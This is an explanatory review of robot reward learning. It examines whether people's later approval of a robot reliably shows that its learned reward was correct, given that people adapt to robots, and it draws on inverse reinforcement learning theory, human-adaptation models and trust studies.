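# Human adaptation to robots and what later approval shows about a learned reward

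## Why is approval used to judge a learned reward, and how can adaptation affect it?

In reward learning, a robot infers what a person wants from what the person does. The person demonstrates a task, corrects the robot's movements or picks the better of two attempts. The robot uses this evidence to build a numerical description of the person's aims, then plans actions that score well on it. Researchers usually check the result by asking whether the person approves of what the robot does.

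Approval is hard to interpret because people change while they work with a robot. They work around its behavior, get better at handling it, learn what to expect, and sometimes come to want different things. If someone approves of a robot after five weeks, the robot may have inferred the right aims, or the person may have got used to the wrong ones.

Suppose Ana has a robot arm in her kitchen and wants it to put away the clean dishes. She likes her mugs on the high shelf above the kettle. But steering the arm that high with a joystick is fiddly, so when she demonstrates the job she puts the mugs on the low shelf by the sink. The robot infers that mugs belong on the low shelf and puts them there from then on.

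### From demonstration to rating

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that might happen, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In chess, it can simply be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In reinforcement learning, a machine can use this function to find good behaviour by trial and error. Housework has no agreed scoring. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an older complaint that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on which reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Rewards written by hand can also lead to unintended behaviour. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, mention a simulated robot that was meant to slide a block across a table but learned to slide the whole table.

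Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the problem backwards. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, and what comes out is the learned reward. In the version that Palan and colleagues used, the designer lists some features of a movement, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a whole movement from start to finish (a trajectory), Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature totals, and w is the list of weights. For Ana's robot the features might be how far the mugs end up from the kettle, how long the job takes and how close the arm comes to the glasses. Learning the reward means learning the weights. Nobody demonstrates perfectly, so the method assumes only that people are more likely to demonstrate better movements:

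P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(ξ))

When β is zero, the person moves at random. As β increases, the person more reliably demonstrates whatever scores best under their own reward. The algorithm then assigns most probability to the weights that make the observed demonstrations likely.

Palan and colleagues ran the whole sequence with 15 people and a real robot arm, which had to reach a goal without hitting a block or rising far above the table. Each person taught the robot in two ways. In one, they used a keyboard to give five demonstrations, which fed a standard IRL method. In the other, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 questions, each a choice between two movements. The researchers trained the robot in simulation on each learned reward. The real arm then performed three movements for each reward in a scene with a different layout, and the person rated them. The teaching took about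 half an hour and the rating came soon after, whereas in a home weeks may pass between the demonstration and the rating.

### Why researchers ask for approval

In a simulation, researchers can compare a learned reward with the true one because they chose the true one themselves. Palan and colleagues picked a "true" set of weights, generated demonstrations from it, and measured how closely the learned weights matched its direction, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. Researchers can't make this comparison for Ana because she has no set of weights they can look up.

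Some user studies avoid this problem by telling people what to want. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which questions a robot should ask, the researchers told participants to prefer an arm that kept clear of electronics and a mobile robot that kept off asphalt roads. They could then correlate each learned reward with the one they had assigned. Palan and colleagues also gave participants the goal in advance. This makes measurement cleaner, but it tests how well a method recovers an assigned preference rather than a person's own, such as Ana's liking for the high shelf.

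More demonstrations would not settle the matter either. Infinitely many rewards fit any set of demonstrations, however large, according to *Reward Compatibility* (2025). One of them, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, is a reward of zero everywhere, under which no behaviour is better than any other. Less trivial cases are easy to construct. Rawat and Rust set out the standard recipe. Take the true reward r(s, a) for doing action a in state s, choose any function h that gives each state a number, and form

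r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, the sum runs over all the states s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Whatever h adds on arrival in a state it takes away on departure, so the best course of action stays the same and no observer of that behaviour could tell r_h from r. Change the probabilities p, though, and the terms no longer cancel. Two rewards can agree about every dish in Ana's present kitchen and disagree once she puts in a new cupboard.

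Rawat and Rust credit Cao and colleagues with showing mathematically that a person's reward can be determined up to a constant by observing that person in two environments that work differently enough. I don't expect this to help much in homes, because few people would change their home that much for an experiment. The method also assumes that the person's reward stays the same in both environments.

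The person's ability is another source of ambiguity. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that the same behaviour fits many pairs of a reward and a way of planning. A person who puts the mugs on the low shelf may want them there and steer well, or may want them on the high shelf and steer badly. A problem like Ana's arose in the user study for *I Know What You Meant* (2020), where limits on control, including noise in the robot's motion, kept people from demonstrating what they wanted, and a standard IRL method learned to copy what they had managed to do.

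A learned reward can also be judged by how well it predicts what people do. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, learned reward weights from 19 people's demonstrations of a short assembly task and used them to predict each person's next action while building a model aeroplane. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for picking an available action at random. But random weights on the same features reached 82.8%, so predictions can be accurate even when the weights are far from correct. People also do not always want a robot to act as they do. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people do not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they drive themselves. Approval has an advantage here because it concerns the robot's behaviour directly. Ana could not show the arm how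 to reach the high shelf, but she can see that the mugs are in the wrong place and say so.

### What the usual measures ask

Endorsement, or approval, covers ratings, choices between robots and continued use. These ask for rather different judgements.

People usually rate their agreement with a statement on a five- or seven-point scale. Palan and colleagues used "The robot accomplished the task well", which is about the outcome, and "The robot did what I wanted", which compares the outcome with the person's wishes. They also asked whether the system was easy to train and whether the person would use it again, which are questions about the teaching method. Participants in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) watched the best available movement under their own learned reward and rated the statement "The displayed trajectory fits my preferences on the task." This is about as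 close to the learned reward as a questionnaire can get, but the rating reflects the preferences the person has on the day they give it.

Trust scales are a less direct measure. The Muir questionnaire, which *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reprints, has five items. One is about whether the robot performs its function properly, but two are about whether the person can predict it and whether it responds the same way in similar circumstances. A robot that puts Ana's mugs on the wrong shelf every day would score well on both of those. Other scales separate these judgements. *Intent-Handover* (2025), for example, scored competence, reliability and benevolence (whether the robot seems to act in the user's interest) as distinct parts of trust. In the literature that *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) covers,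 26.5% of the articles used custom questions and 20.6% used validated instruments, which makes it hard to compare trust scores across studies.

People who choose between options don't have to decide what a rating of six means. The 25 participants in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) filled in a seven-point questionnaire after each version of a robot's interface and picked the version they preferred after each task. But a choice only ranks the options offered, so if both robots put the mugs in the wrong place, Ana will still prefer one of them.

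Continued use requires no stated judgement. Ana may keep the robot running because it does what she wants, or because she would rather find mugs on the wrong shelf than unload the dishwasher herself. Early use also reflects the novelty effect, an increase that comes from interest in a new technology rather than from any real improvement. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families' use of a robot at home generally fell as the novelty wore off, though use of the core activities fell less than use of the jokes and dances.

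Different measures of approval can also disagree. In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), one man ran five sessions with a robot pacer. His rating of "fun" fell slightly after the first session, while his rating of "would use again" rose gradually. This result comes from a single runner, but *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* reports a similar disagreement among customers of a small supermarket, whose behaviour suggested a very different evaluation of a wine-recommending robot from the one in their survey answers.

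### What can change between the demonstration and the rating

Suppose that on the first evening Ana rates the statement "The robot did what I wanted" three out of seven, and five weeks later she rates it six. The learned reward is the same, and the robot still puts the mugs on the low shelf. Five things about Ana may have changed.

Her strategy may be different. She has moved the kettle next to the sink, so the low shelf is now the handy one. Formal models of adaptation mostly describe this kind of change, in which a person switches to another way of doing the task. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), which followed blind people using a navigation robot through three sessions in three weeks, reports that early behaviour often differs substantially from stable use.

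She may have become better at steering the arm and at knowing when to keep her hands out of its way. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) allows for the possibility that practice alone could shift approval. Care providers teach a pair of robot arms, one group after a practice visit and the other without one, and the researchers compare the groups on usability, acceptance, trust and workload.

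She may have come to expect what the robot does. On the first evening she opened the high cupboard and found it empty, and now she goes straight to the low shelf. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes from earlier research that people's expectations about a robot's role may develop or shift during long deployments as the novelty fades.

Her preferences may have changed, so that she now likes the mugs down there and would keep them there even if the robot broke down for good and the kettle went back to its old place. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) includes a model that allows for something like this, in which a person who watches the robot's actions and their results may change their own reward function to match the robot's.

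Her standard for rating may have changed instead. She may have given a six on the first evening because the robot did the task just as she would have, and a six in the fifth week because nothing broke. Researchers who study questionnaires call this response shift.

After a change of strategy, skill or expectations, Ana may still want her mugs on the high shelf but mind less that they are elsewhere. After a change of preference, she no longer wants them there, so the learned reward now fits her, although it was wrong when the robot inferred it. A change of standard can raise her approval rating without changing how she feels about the mugs.

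### The central problem

Ana's neighbour Ben owns the same robot and has always kept his mugs on a low shelf. He demonstrates the low shelf, the robot learns it, and after five weeks he gives a six. The robot inferred his wishes correctly and Ana's incorrectly, but a researcher who sees only the demonstrations, the robots' behaviour and the later ratings cannot tell the two households apart. A high later rating can follow from either a correct reward or a wrong one that the person has adjusted to.

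A made-up example shows how much adaptation can weaken approval as evidence. Suppose 80% of people whose robot has the right reward rate it six or higher, while only 20% of those whose robot has the wrong reward do so on the first evening. If right and wrong rewards are equally common, a high rating that evening means the reward is 80% likely to be right. Suppose that after five weeks of adjustment, 60% of people with the wrong reward also rate the robot six or higher, while the figure for the right reward is still 80%. A high rating then means the reward is only about 57% likely to be right.

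People's ratings of a robot sometimes depend more on how long they have spent with it than on what it does. *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) reports an experiment in which people interacted twice with the humanoid robot iCub. Their sense of closeness to it changed with the time they spent together, but not with how adaptive the robot was. Feeling close to a robot is different from endorsing a learned reward, so this result makes the problem plausible but doesn't measure its size.

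Even if Ana is content, it matters whether the robot was right about her, because a learned reward has to work in situations nobody demonstrated. That is much of the reason for learning a reward instead of copying movements. Ana has adjusted to what the robot does with the mugs, but not to what it will do with the wine glasses, which she also likes up high. Palan and colleagues found that a learned reward can fail badly when the situation changes. In several cases, IRL had put too much weight on avoiding collisions, and when the block stood closer to the arm than it had during training, the arm made no attempt to reach the goal.

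Adaptation comes from working with the robot, so it differs from passing excitement about a new device and from answering to please the experimenter. The wish to please can be strong. In 450 interviews in Bangalore, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) found that people were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a device they believed the interviewer had developed (*“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*).

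Adaptation can lower approval too. Once Ana steers well, she may notice how slow the arm is, or she may have expected it to correct itself by now. One participant in *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) felt better prepared as the sessions went on but reflected less, because the robot had become predictable. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), where a robot tried to get people on their feet during breaks, fewer of them stood up immediately in the second session. The researchers suggest that novelty and politeness may have worn off, and that people may have realised the robot would not respond to what they did. Ben's rating could likewise fall from six to four, even if his mugs are exactly where he has always wanted them.

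## How do people adapt to a robot, and how is this modelled?

When Ana moved her kettle next to the sink, she changed how she does a task because of what her robot does. Researchers have built models to predict such changes so that robots can plan around them. Each model is a rule for how a person's next action depends on what has happened so far, but the models differ in what can change about the person. In the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, the person switches to the robot's way of doing a task. In a game-theoretic model from some of the same researchers, the person learns what the robot can and can't do. A later approach covers almost anything the person is still learning about, such as how a robot arm responds to their commands.

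### Switching to the robot's way

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) starts with a person and a robot that have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it clockwise, which leaves the robot facing the door, or counter-clockwise, which leaves it facing away. Clockwise is better because it gives the robot's forward-facing sensor a clear view of the door. Someone new to the task doesn't know this and may prefer counter-clockwise. If the two try to turn the table in different directions, it doesn't move.

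Many earlier methods used one-way adaptation, in which the robot infers the person's preference and follows it, even if the preference is based on a mistaken belief about the robot. A robot that never gives way avoids this problem but may lose the person's trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues wanted mutual adaptation, in which the robot guides people who are willing to change and gives way to those who aren't. The robot must therefore estimate how willing each person is to change.

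In the model, a mode is a way of doing the task. When the person and the robot are in different modes, the person's next action follows the robot's mode with probability α and their own with probability 1 − α. This α is the person's adaptability, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who always does. The model also includes a small chance of some other action, which leaves the estimate of α unchanged.

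In this model, people react only to the last k steps. The person's mode is the one they followed most often during those steps, and the robot's mode is defined the same way. The short memory reflects Herbert Simon's argument that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions.

Designers have to supply the modes, which is easy for a table that turns only two ways. For harder tasks, Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest grouping demonstrations and learning a reward function for each group, so that each mode would have its own learned reward.

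### How the robot estimates adaptability

The robot in the table task considers five possible values of α and starts by treating them as equally likely. The first disagreement tells it nothing, because the person hasn't yet seen what the robot will do. After that, it applies Bayes' rule whenever the person refuses to switch or switches:

new probability of α ∝ (probability of the person's action, given α) × (old probability of α)

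The probability of a refusal is 1 − α, which is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for the five values of α. After a refusal, the robot multiplies each of these by the starting probability of 0.2, which gives 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. These add up to 0.5, so the robot divides each by 0.5 to get probabilities that add up to 1.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
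| At the start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After one refusal | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| After one switch | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The mean is also the robot's prediction of how likely the person is to switch next time. A single refusal cuts it from a half to a quarter. In an earlier conference paper on the model, *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues note that the estimate stops changing once the person and the robot agree.

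The robot must then decide whether to keep turning the table clockwise. It can observe the table's angle and the recent modes, but not α. This mix of visible and hidden facts makes the problem a mixed-observability Markov decision process, and a planner searches for the actions with the highest expected total reward. The designers gave a positive reward for finishing either way, with the amounts depending on the drawbacks of each. Trying clockwise again may waste time, but the person's response will improve the estimate of α.

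Consider a simplified example with made-up values. Suppose the clockwise finish is worth 100, the other finish is worth 65, and another round of disagreement reduces either value by a tenth. Giving way now earns 65. Holding out for one more round earns 90 if the person switches and 58.5 if the robot then has to give way. At the starting estimate of 0.5, holding out is worth about 74 on average. After one refusal it is worth about 66, still slightly more than giving way. After two it is worth about 64, which is less than giving way, so the robot gives way. In a simulation by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot also gave way after two steps to a person with α = 0.

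This robot's designers decided that facing the door is better, and the robot estimates only whether the person will go along with that aim, without checking whether they share it. People who worked with this planner changed direction more often than people whose robot had learned their preference, but someone who ends up turning the table clockwise may still prefer counter-clockwise.

### Why one step of memory was too short

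The choice of k can change how the robot interprets an action. In a pilot with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set k to 1. In 23% of the samples, the person and the robot kept swapping modes at the same moment, like two pedestrians who meet in a narrow street and both step to the same side.

For example, the person might try to turn the table counter-clockwise for two steps while the robot tries to turn it clockwise. On the third step the robot switches to counter-clockwise, but the person switches to clockwise at the same time, so they still disagree. On the fourth step the person goes back to counter-clockwise.

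On the fourth move, the person returns to what they wanted all along. With k = 1, the robot compares this move only with the third step, when the robot was turning counter-clockwise, so it counts the move as adopting its mode and raises its estimate of α. With k = 3, the person's most frequent mode over the last three steps is counter-clockwise and the robot's is clockwise, so the same move counts as a refusal. If all values of α start out equally probable, the mean estimate of α after these moves is 0.58 with k = 1 and 0.43 with k = 3. The robot with the shorter memory then resists someone who is insisting on their own mode, and some people in the pilot strongly disliked this.

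As the memory length k increases, the number of situations the planner must consider grows exponentially, and the robot responds more slowly when a person really changes. Nikolaidis and colleagues used k = 3 in their later experiments because it described people's behaviour in the table task well.

### What adaptability measures

A follow-up experiment suggests that α depends partly on what people expect from the robot, so it is not purely a personality trait. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 58 people do the table task and then pass the robot in a hallway, where the two had to end up on opposite sides. They made the robot's plan conflict with the side each person had said they preferred. Both tasks took place on a screen, and people clicked buttons to choose their moves.

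In the hallway, 79% of the people who had held out in the table task held out again, while only 50% of those who had switched in the table task switched again. Behaviour in the first task predicted behaviour in the second but explained only about 12% of the variation.

People's comments help explain the pattern. Those who had held out had seen the robot give way, and many expected it to do so again. One wrote that the robot "would eventually figure it out". Those who had switched early had never found out whether it would give way. Some of them then held out in the hallway because they were walking on the right, which they considered the correct side.

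A refusal can therefore come from a strong preference, from an expectation that the robot will yield, or from a social rule. The model represents all three with a low α. If Ana keeps moving her mugs back to the high shelf, she may care a lot about the shelf, or she may think the robot will eventually learn. If she stops, we can't tell from her behaviour whether she has changed her mind or given up on teaching the robot.

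### Learning what the robot can do

People often respond to a robot without copying it. If a robot knocks a bin off a table, it makes sense to move the bin next time. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) call this partial adaptation and model it as a change in what the person believes the robot can do.

Their task was to clear a table. The person could put cups in a blue bin, move a bin, or empty a bottle of water. The robot could stay idle, pick up the closest bottle, or pick up both. People didn't know that the robot had no information about where a second, green bin stood, and so could push that bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table. They also didn't know that the robot couldn't lift the far bottle while it was full, because it was too heavy for the robot's motors at that distance.

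The score for each round was the number of objects that ended up in the bins:

| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot has this table from the start, but the person begins with a mistaken version in which clearing the cups is always the best response. In each round, the robot chooses a row and the person chooses the column that looks best to them. After seeing the result, the person learns the true values in that row with probability α and otherwise learns nothing. In the table-carrying task, α was instead the probability that the person switched to the robot's mode.

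The robot therefore has to choose between earning points now and teaching the person something useful for later. If it tries to pick up both bottles, it earns nothing in the first round, because the person doesn't yet know to empty the far one. But the attempt shows them the problem, and the robot can then earn four points in each later round.

The researchers compared a robot that planned for partial adaptation with one that planned for complete adaptation. The second robot's planner assumed that a person who learned anything would learn the whole table, whichever row they had seen. The difference is easy to work out for three rounds with α = 0.9, the value in the experiment:

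- The partial-adaptation robot tries to pick up both bottles every time. Its expected scores are 0, 3.6 and 3.96, or 7.56 in total.
- The complete-adaptation robot picks up the closest bottle first, then tries both bottles twice. It expects 1, 3.6 and 3.96, or 8.56 in total, because its planner assumes that the first round teaches the person about the far bottle too.
- If people actually learn only the row they have seen, the complete-adaptation robot can expect 1, 0 and 3.6, or 4.6 in total.

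Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues ran the experiment with 60 people from a university campus, each of whom worked with one version of the robot for three rounds. In half of the groups, the robot had to infer from people's actions whether they had learned. In the other half, an experimenter asked each person after every round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed the result into the robot's program. Teams with the partial-adaptation robot scored 42% higher on average when it had to infer learning, and 52% higher when the experimenter supplied the answer. Planning for partial adaptation raised scores by a statistically significant amount, but telling the robot directly whether people had learned made no significant difference.

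People didn't follow the model exactly. Where the robot had to infer learning, 6 of the 10 people with the complete-adaptation robot failed to empty the far bottle in the second round, as the partial-adaptation model would predict. But 3 of the 11 people with the partial-adaptation robot emptied it in the first round, before they had any evidence that they needed to, and said there was enough time. By the second round, 73% of that group had learned the right response, compared with the 90% the model assumed. All of them had learned it by the third round.

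The researchers also ran simulations on 1,000 randomly generated payoff tables for each number of rounds. The partial-adaptation robot did better over a wide range. Its advantage shrank when there were many rounds, because the simulated people eventually learned the true payoffs whichever robot they worked with.

### When teaching pays off

A mathematical result for the model also shows when a robot should stop teaching. If the robot can see whether the person has learned, then once the best plan has led the person to learn a row, the robot should play the best row the person knows until the end.

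A robot following the best plan does not go back to teaching after settling for a row, even though an unlearned row could be worth more. Teaching loses points now and earns them back over the remaining rounds, so if teaching the better row is worthwhile with five rounds left, it was even more worthwhile with six. The robot would therefore have tried that row before settling for the lesser one.

Planning is much easier when the robot can see what the person has learned, because the work then grows only in proportion to the number of rows times the number of rounds. When the robot has to infer what the person has learned, each of the m rows can be untried, tried with an uncertain result, or known to be learned, which gives 3^m possible situations.

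A robot may therefore perform badly early on because it is teaching the person, which affects how a researcher interprets approval. Someone who rates the robot after the first round has just seen it fail to lift a bottle. Two rounds later, they may be rating the same plan when it has begun to work.

Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues describe the person as having a reward function that changes over time. It changes because the person revises their belief about which actions will get the most objects into the bins. Their preference for having as many objects there as possible stays the same from the first round to the last. Similarly, Ana might accept the low shelf after seeing the arm drop a mug on its way to the high one, and still want her mugs up high.

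### Learning how the robot moves

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) put fewer limits on what a person can learn. They give the person an internal model, θ, a set of numbers describing whatever the person is still learning about. It might describe how sluggish a robot arm is, which goal the person is aiming for, or how they weigh accuracy against effort. As in IRL, the person is more likely to choose better actions, but here their current θ determines which actions count as better.

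After each action, the person sees what happened and updates:

θ at the next step = f(θ at the start, everything seen so far, everything done so far)

Someone who expects a robot arm to respond at once might gesture forward, see it lag, and expect a lag next time. The function f describes how people learn, but nobody knows its exact form. Some earlier work assumed a form, such as Bayesian updating. Tian and colleagues instead trained a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, on recordings of people getting used to a robot.

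The recordings contain people's actions but not their internal models, so training fits f and the starting θ to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. In the general case, this takes too much computation because a person whose θ keeps changing follows a new plan at every step. Tian and colleagues simplified the problem by treating the robot's motion as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, which gives a direct formula for the best action under any θ.

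Once the robot has an estimate of f, its planner can treat the person's θ as part of the situation, alongside the position of the arm. Actions that change the person's understanding then become part of the plan. In the teaching experiments, the robot had this reward:

−‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

Here θ* is the correct description of the robot, u_H is the person's command, and u is what the arm does. The first term penalises the gap between the person's understanding of the robot and θ*. The second penalises departures from the person's command. So the robot has a reason to intervene while the person is mistaken and to stop when they understand.

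In simulation, the robot stopped by itself in every setting but one. In that setting, the simulated learner ignored small errors in controlling an arm, so the robot had to keep exaggerating them.

### What happened with real people

Tian and colleagues used data from 12 people to model how people learn, then recruited 10 others for the main study. Each person steered a seven-jointed robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, and tried to move the arm around four goals in a diamond shape. The researchers changed the software to bias the arm in one of two directions. Each person worked with one bias while the robot taught them and with the other while they learned alone, and the order varied between people. They made three attempts of about a minute each in each condition.

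When the robot was teaching, it began by exaggerating the bias so people would notice it sooner. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones than when they learned alone. But they didn't report that the robot was easier to control or that they understood it better. The researchers suggest the sessions may have been too short for people to notice a difference.

The researchers couldn't observe people's internal models, so they judged them by the quality of people's commands. They measured those commands while the robot was still modifying the arm's movement, so the study doesn't show how well people would steer once the teaching stopped. But it does show that a change in skill may not show up in a questionnaire. Ana could become much better at steering her arm while her rating of it stayed the same.

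### Can these models represent a change in preference?

Tian and colleagues' approach comes closest, because θ can include the weights of the person's own reward function. They tested this with simulated people. In one task, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, but only one had enough room. In the other, the person wanted to move the arm to a cup in a straight line, but the robot had information that a grasp from above was more likely to succeed.

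In these tasks, the robot was rewarded for completing the task in the way that worked and for intervening little, but not for changing the person's mind. The robot that planned with a model of human learning still pushed harder at first, which changed the simulated person's goal or preferred movement and reduced the help they needed later. A robot that treated people as unchanging didn't push hard enough to change them, and eventually just carried out their commands.

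These results depend on the assumption that the robot knows best. They also don't establish whether the simulated person's reward changed. Tian and colleagues point out that it could be seen as fixed while the person's subgoals changed. Someone who switches trays may have wanted all along to put the object wherever it would fit. The switch would reflect a change in what they ultimately value only if the new tray mattered to them for some reason beyond having room.

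The other two models are less useful here. The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model predicts when a person will switch but not why, so it doesn't distinguish someone who has been persuaded from someone who has given up. The game-theoretic model gives a reason for the switch but assumes the person's aim stays fixed. If Ana starts putting her own mugs on the low shelf, each model could fit her behaviour, but none would by itself show that she had stopped wanting them on the high one.

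### Where the modelling stands

Research in this area has grown quickly, but much of it rests on small studies. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed work published before January 2024 on people and artificial agents that adapt to each other. They count 69 papers on two-way adaptation, out of a total they give as 77 in some places and 82 in others. Studies averaged about 20 participants up to 2019 and about 32 from 2020 onwards, and 23 papers did not report a number.

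Kumar and colleagues also found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, although the terms can mean different things. Most of the papers they reviewed looked at decision-making, trust, performance or mental state. Changes in what people value are not among the review's main categories. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, and the reviewers call for longer studies.

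Longer studies matter because the models may not apply to months of use. Nikolaidis and colleagues warn that people are likely to adapt in much more complex ways when they reflect on a long history of interactions, or on what their partner believes. After five weeks, Ana has a long history with her robot, and a model with a three-step memory would leave out nearly all of it.

Some newer work aims to make the robot more flexible. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), an overview of the field, argues that human behaviour is too unpredictable for many of the planning methods designed for teams of machines. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025), the robot keeps a set of acceptable actions for each situation and chooses among them as the person acts, instead of committing to one strategy in advance. For example,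 if someone keeps placing objects along a diagonal, the robot can change its own placements to fit. It can also give the person feedback, with a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how often.

*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) studies people who change their goal partway through a cooking task with up to 30 recipes. The robot compares several possible sequences of the person's past actions with a stored set of strategies to work out when the goal probably changed and which earlier actions still matter. Across three types of simulated or real human behaviour, this method did better than one that passively updated its estimate from each new action.

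Detecting a new goal helps a robot assist with the next step of a recipe, but it doesn't explain why the goal changed. A cook who abandons a soup because the robot is slow at chopping may take the same actions as one who no longer wants soup.

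## Do people still approve of a robot that has changed their strategy?

In short experiments, people mostly kept trusting a robot that had got them to do a task its way, as long as it would also yield to them. The main evidence dates from 2017, when Stefanos Nikolaidis and several groups of colleagues tested robots that planned around how readily people adapt. They asked people how they wanted to do a task, had a robot try to get them to do it the other way, and then asked whether the robot was trustworthy.

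In these experiments, the researchers knew that the robot's goal differed from the one the person had chosen. If people trust such a robot as much as one that follows them, a high trust rating is poor evidence that a robot has the right goal. The comparison with a learned reward is only partial, because these robots got their goals from their designers and not from a mistaken inference from someone's behaviour through IRL.

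### Turning the table

For the table-carrying experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed results from 69 of them. Each person watched videos of a robot called HERB and clicked buttons to turn the table. Before starting, they chose whether the robot should end up facing the door or facing away from it. To encourage them to choose facing away, the worse option, the researchers told them the table started at a slight angle that made this finish look closer. They excluded anyone who still chose the robot's goal of facing the door.

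Each person worked with one of three robots:

- The fixed robot always turned the table clockwise, so nobody could finish without doing the same.
- The mutual-adaptation robot also started clockwise, but gave way to people who seemed unwilling to switch.
- The cross-training robot swapped roles with the person after the first trial, to learn which way they preferred.

With the mutual-adaptation robot, 13 of 23 people (57%) ended up turning the table clockwise, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training (p = 0.036). The cross-training robot had also turned clockwise in the first trial, before people showed it what they wanted, which may be why a few of them changed strategy.

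Everyone who worked with the fixed robot had to switch strategies, and they agreed less strongly on a five-point scale that "HERB is trustworthy" than people who worked with the mutual-adaptation robot (p = 0.048). The two groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought they had collaborated with the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a brief interaction through a screen may not affect satisfaction much. The trust result is weak because it only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05 and was one of three comparisons.

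People's comments fit the trust result. A fifth of those with the fixed robot criticised its behaviour, for example calling it "poorly designed". Among those with the mutual-adaptation robot, 26% said it had adapted to them, and one wrote that it "understood which way I wanted to go". In both groups, some of those who switched strategy made excuses for the robot, such as that it probably could not move backwards.

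### Were the ratings as good as for a robot that follows?

Nikolaidis and colleagues also wanted to show that people rated the mutual-adaptation robot no worse than the cross-training robot. They used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a shortfall of more than a chosen margin, and set the margin at half a point on the five-point scale. Finding no significant difference wouldn't have shown this, because a small study can easily miss a real gap.

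The mutual-adaptation robot passed the test on all five ratings: satisfaction with its performance, its intelligence, its trustworthiness, the quality of its actions and the quality of the collaboration. After a correction for running several tests, it still passed on trustworthiness, actions and collaboration.

But these are averages for whole groups, and 10 of the 23 people with the mutual-adaptation robot kept their stated preference. If giving up that preference lowered a person's trust by a full point and nothing else affected the ratings, the average would fall by 13/23 of a point in the mutual-adaptation group and by 6/23 in the cross-training group, a difference of only about 0.3. So the robot could count as "no worse" even if the people who gave up their preference trusted it a good deal less.

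Comparing trust with how adaptable each person had seemed gives a partial check. With the mutual-adaptation robot, adaptability and trust were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.07), so there was no sign that people who switched trusted it less. With the fixed robot, less adaptable people tended to trust it less, although this wasn't statistically significant (r = 0.45, p = 0.091). The groups were small, so these correlations are imprecise, and the first is consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction.

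The questionnaire also included statements that bear more directly on whether a robot has the right goal, such as "HERB perceived accurately what my goals are" and "HERB made me change my mind during the task." Nikolaidis and colleagues don't report separate results for either. If someone strongly agreed with the second statement and still found the robot trustworthy, that would be much clearer evidence of a person approving of a robot after it influenced them than a group average is.

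### Did trust come before or after switching?

If people trust a robot after switching to its strategy, the switch may not have reduced their trust, or they may have switched because they already trusted it. In a second experiment, participants gave ratings beforehand, so both possibilities can be examined.

The 43 participants did the table task with the mutual-adaptation robot four times, in two parts of two trials each. They rated the robot's trustworthiness and their own confidence before they started and after every trial. Between the two parts, the researchers reset the robot's estimate of each person's adaptability, so it tried to persuade everyone again.

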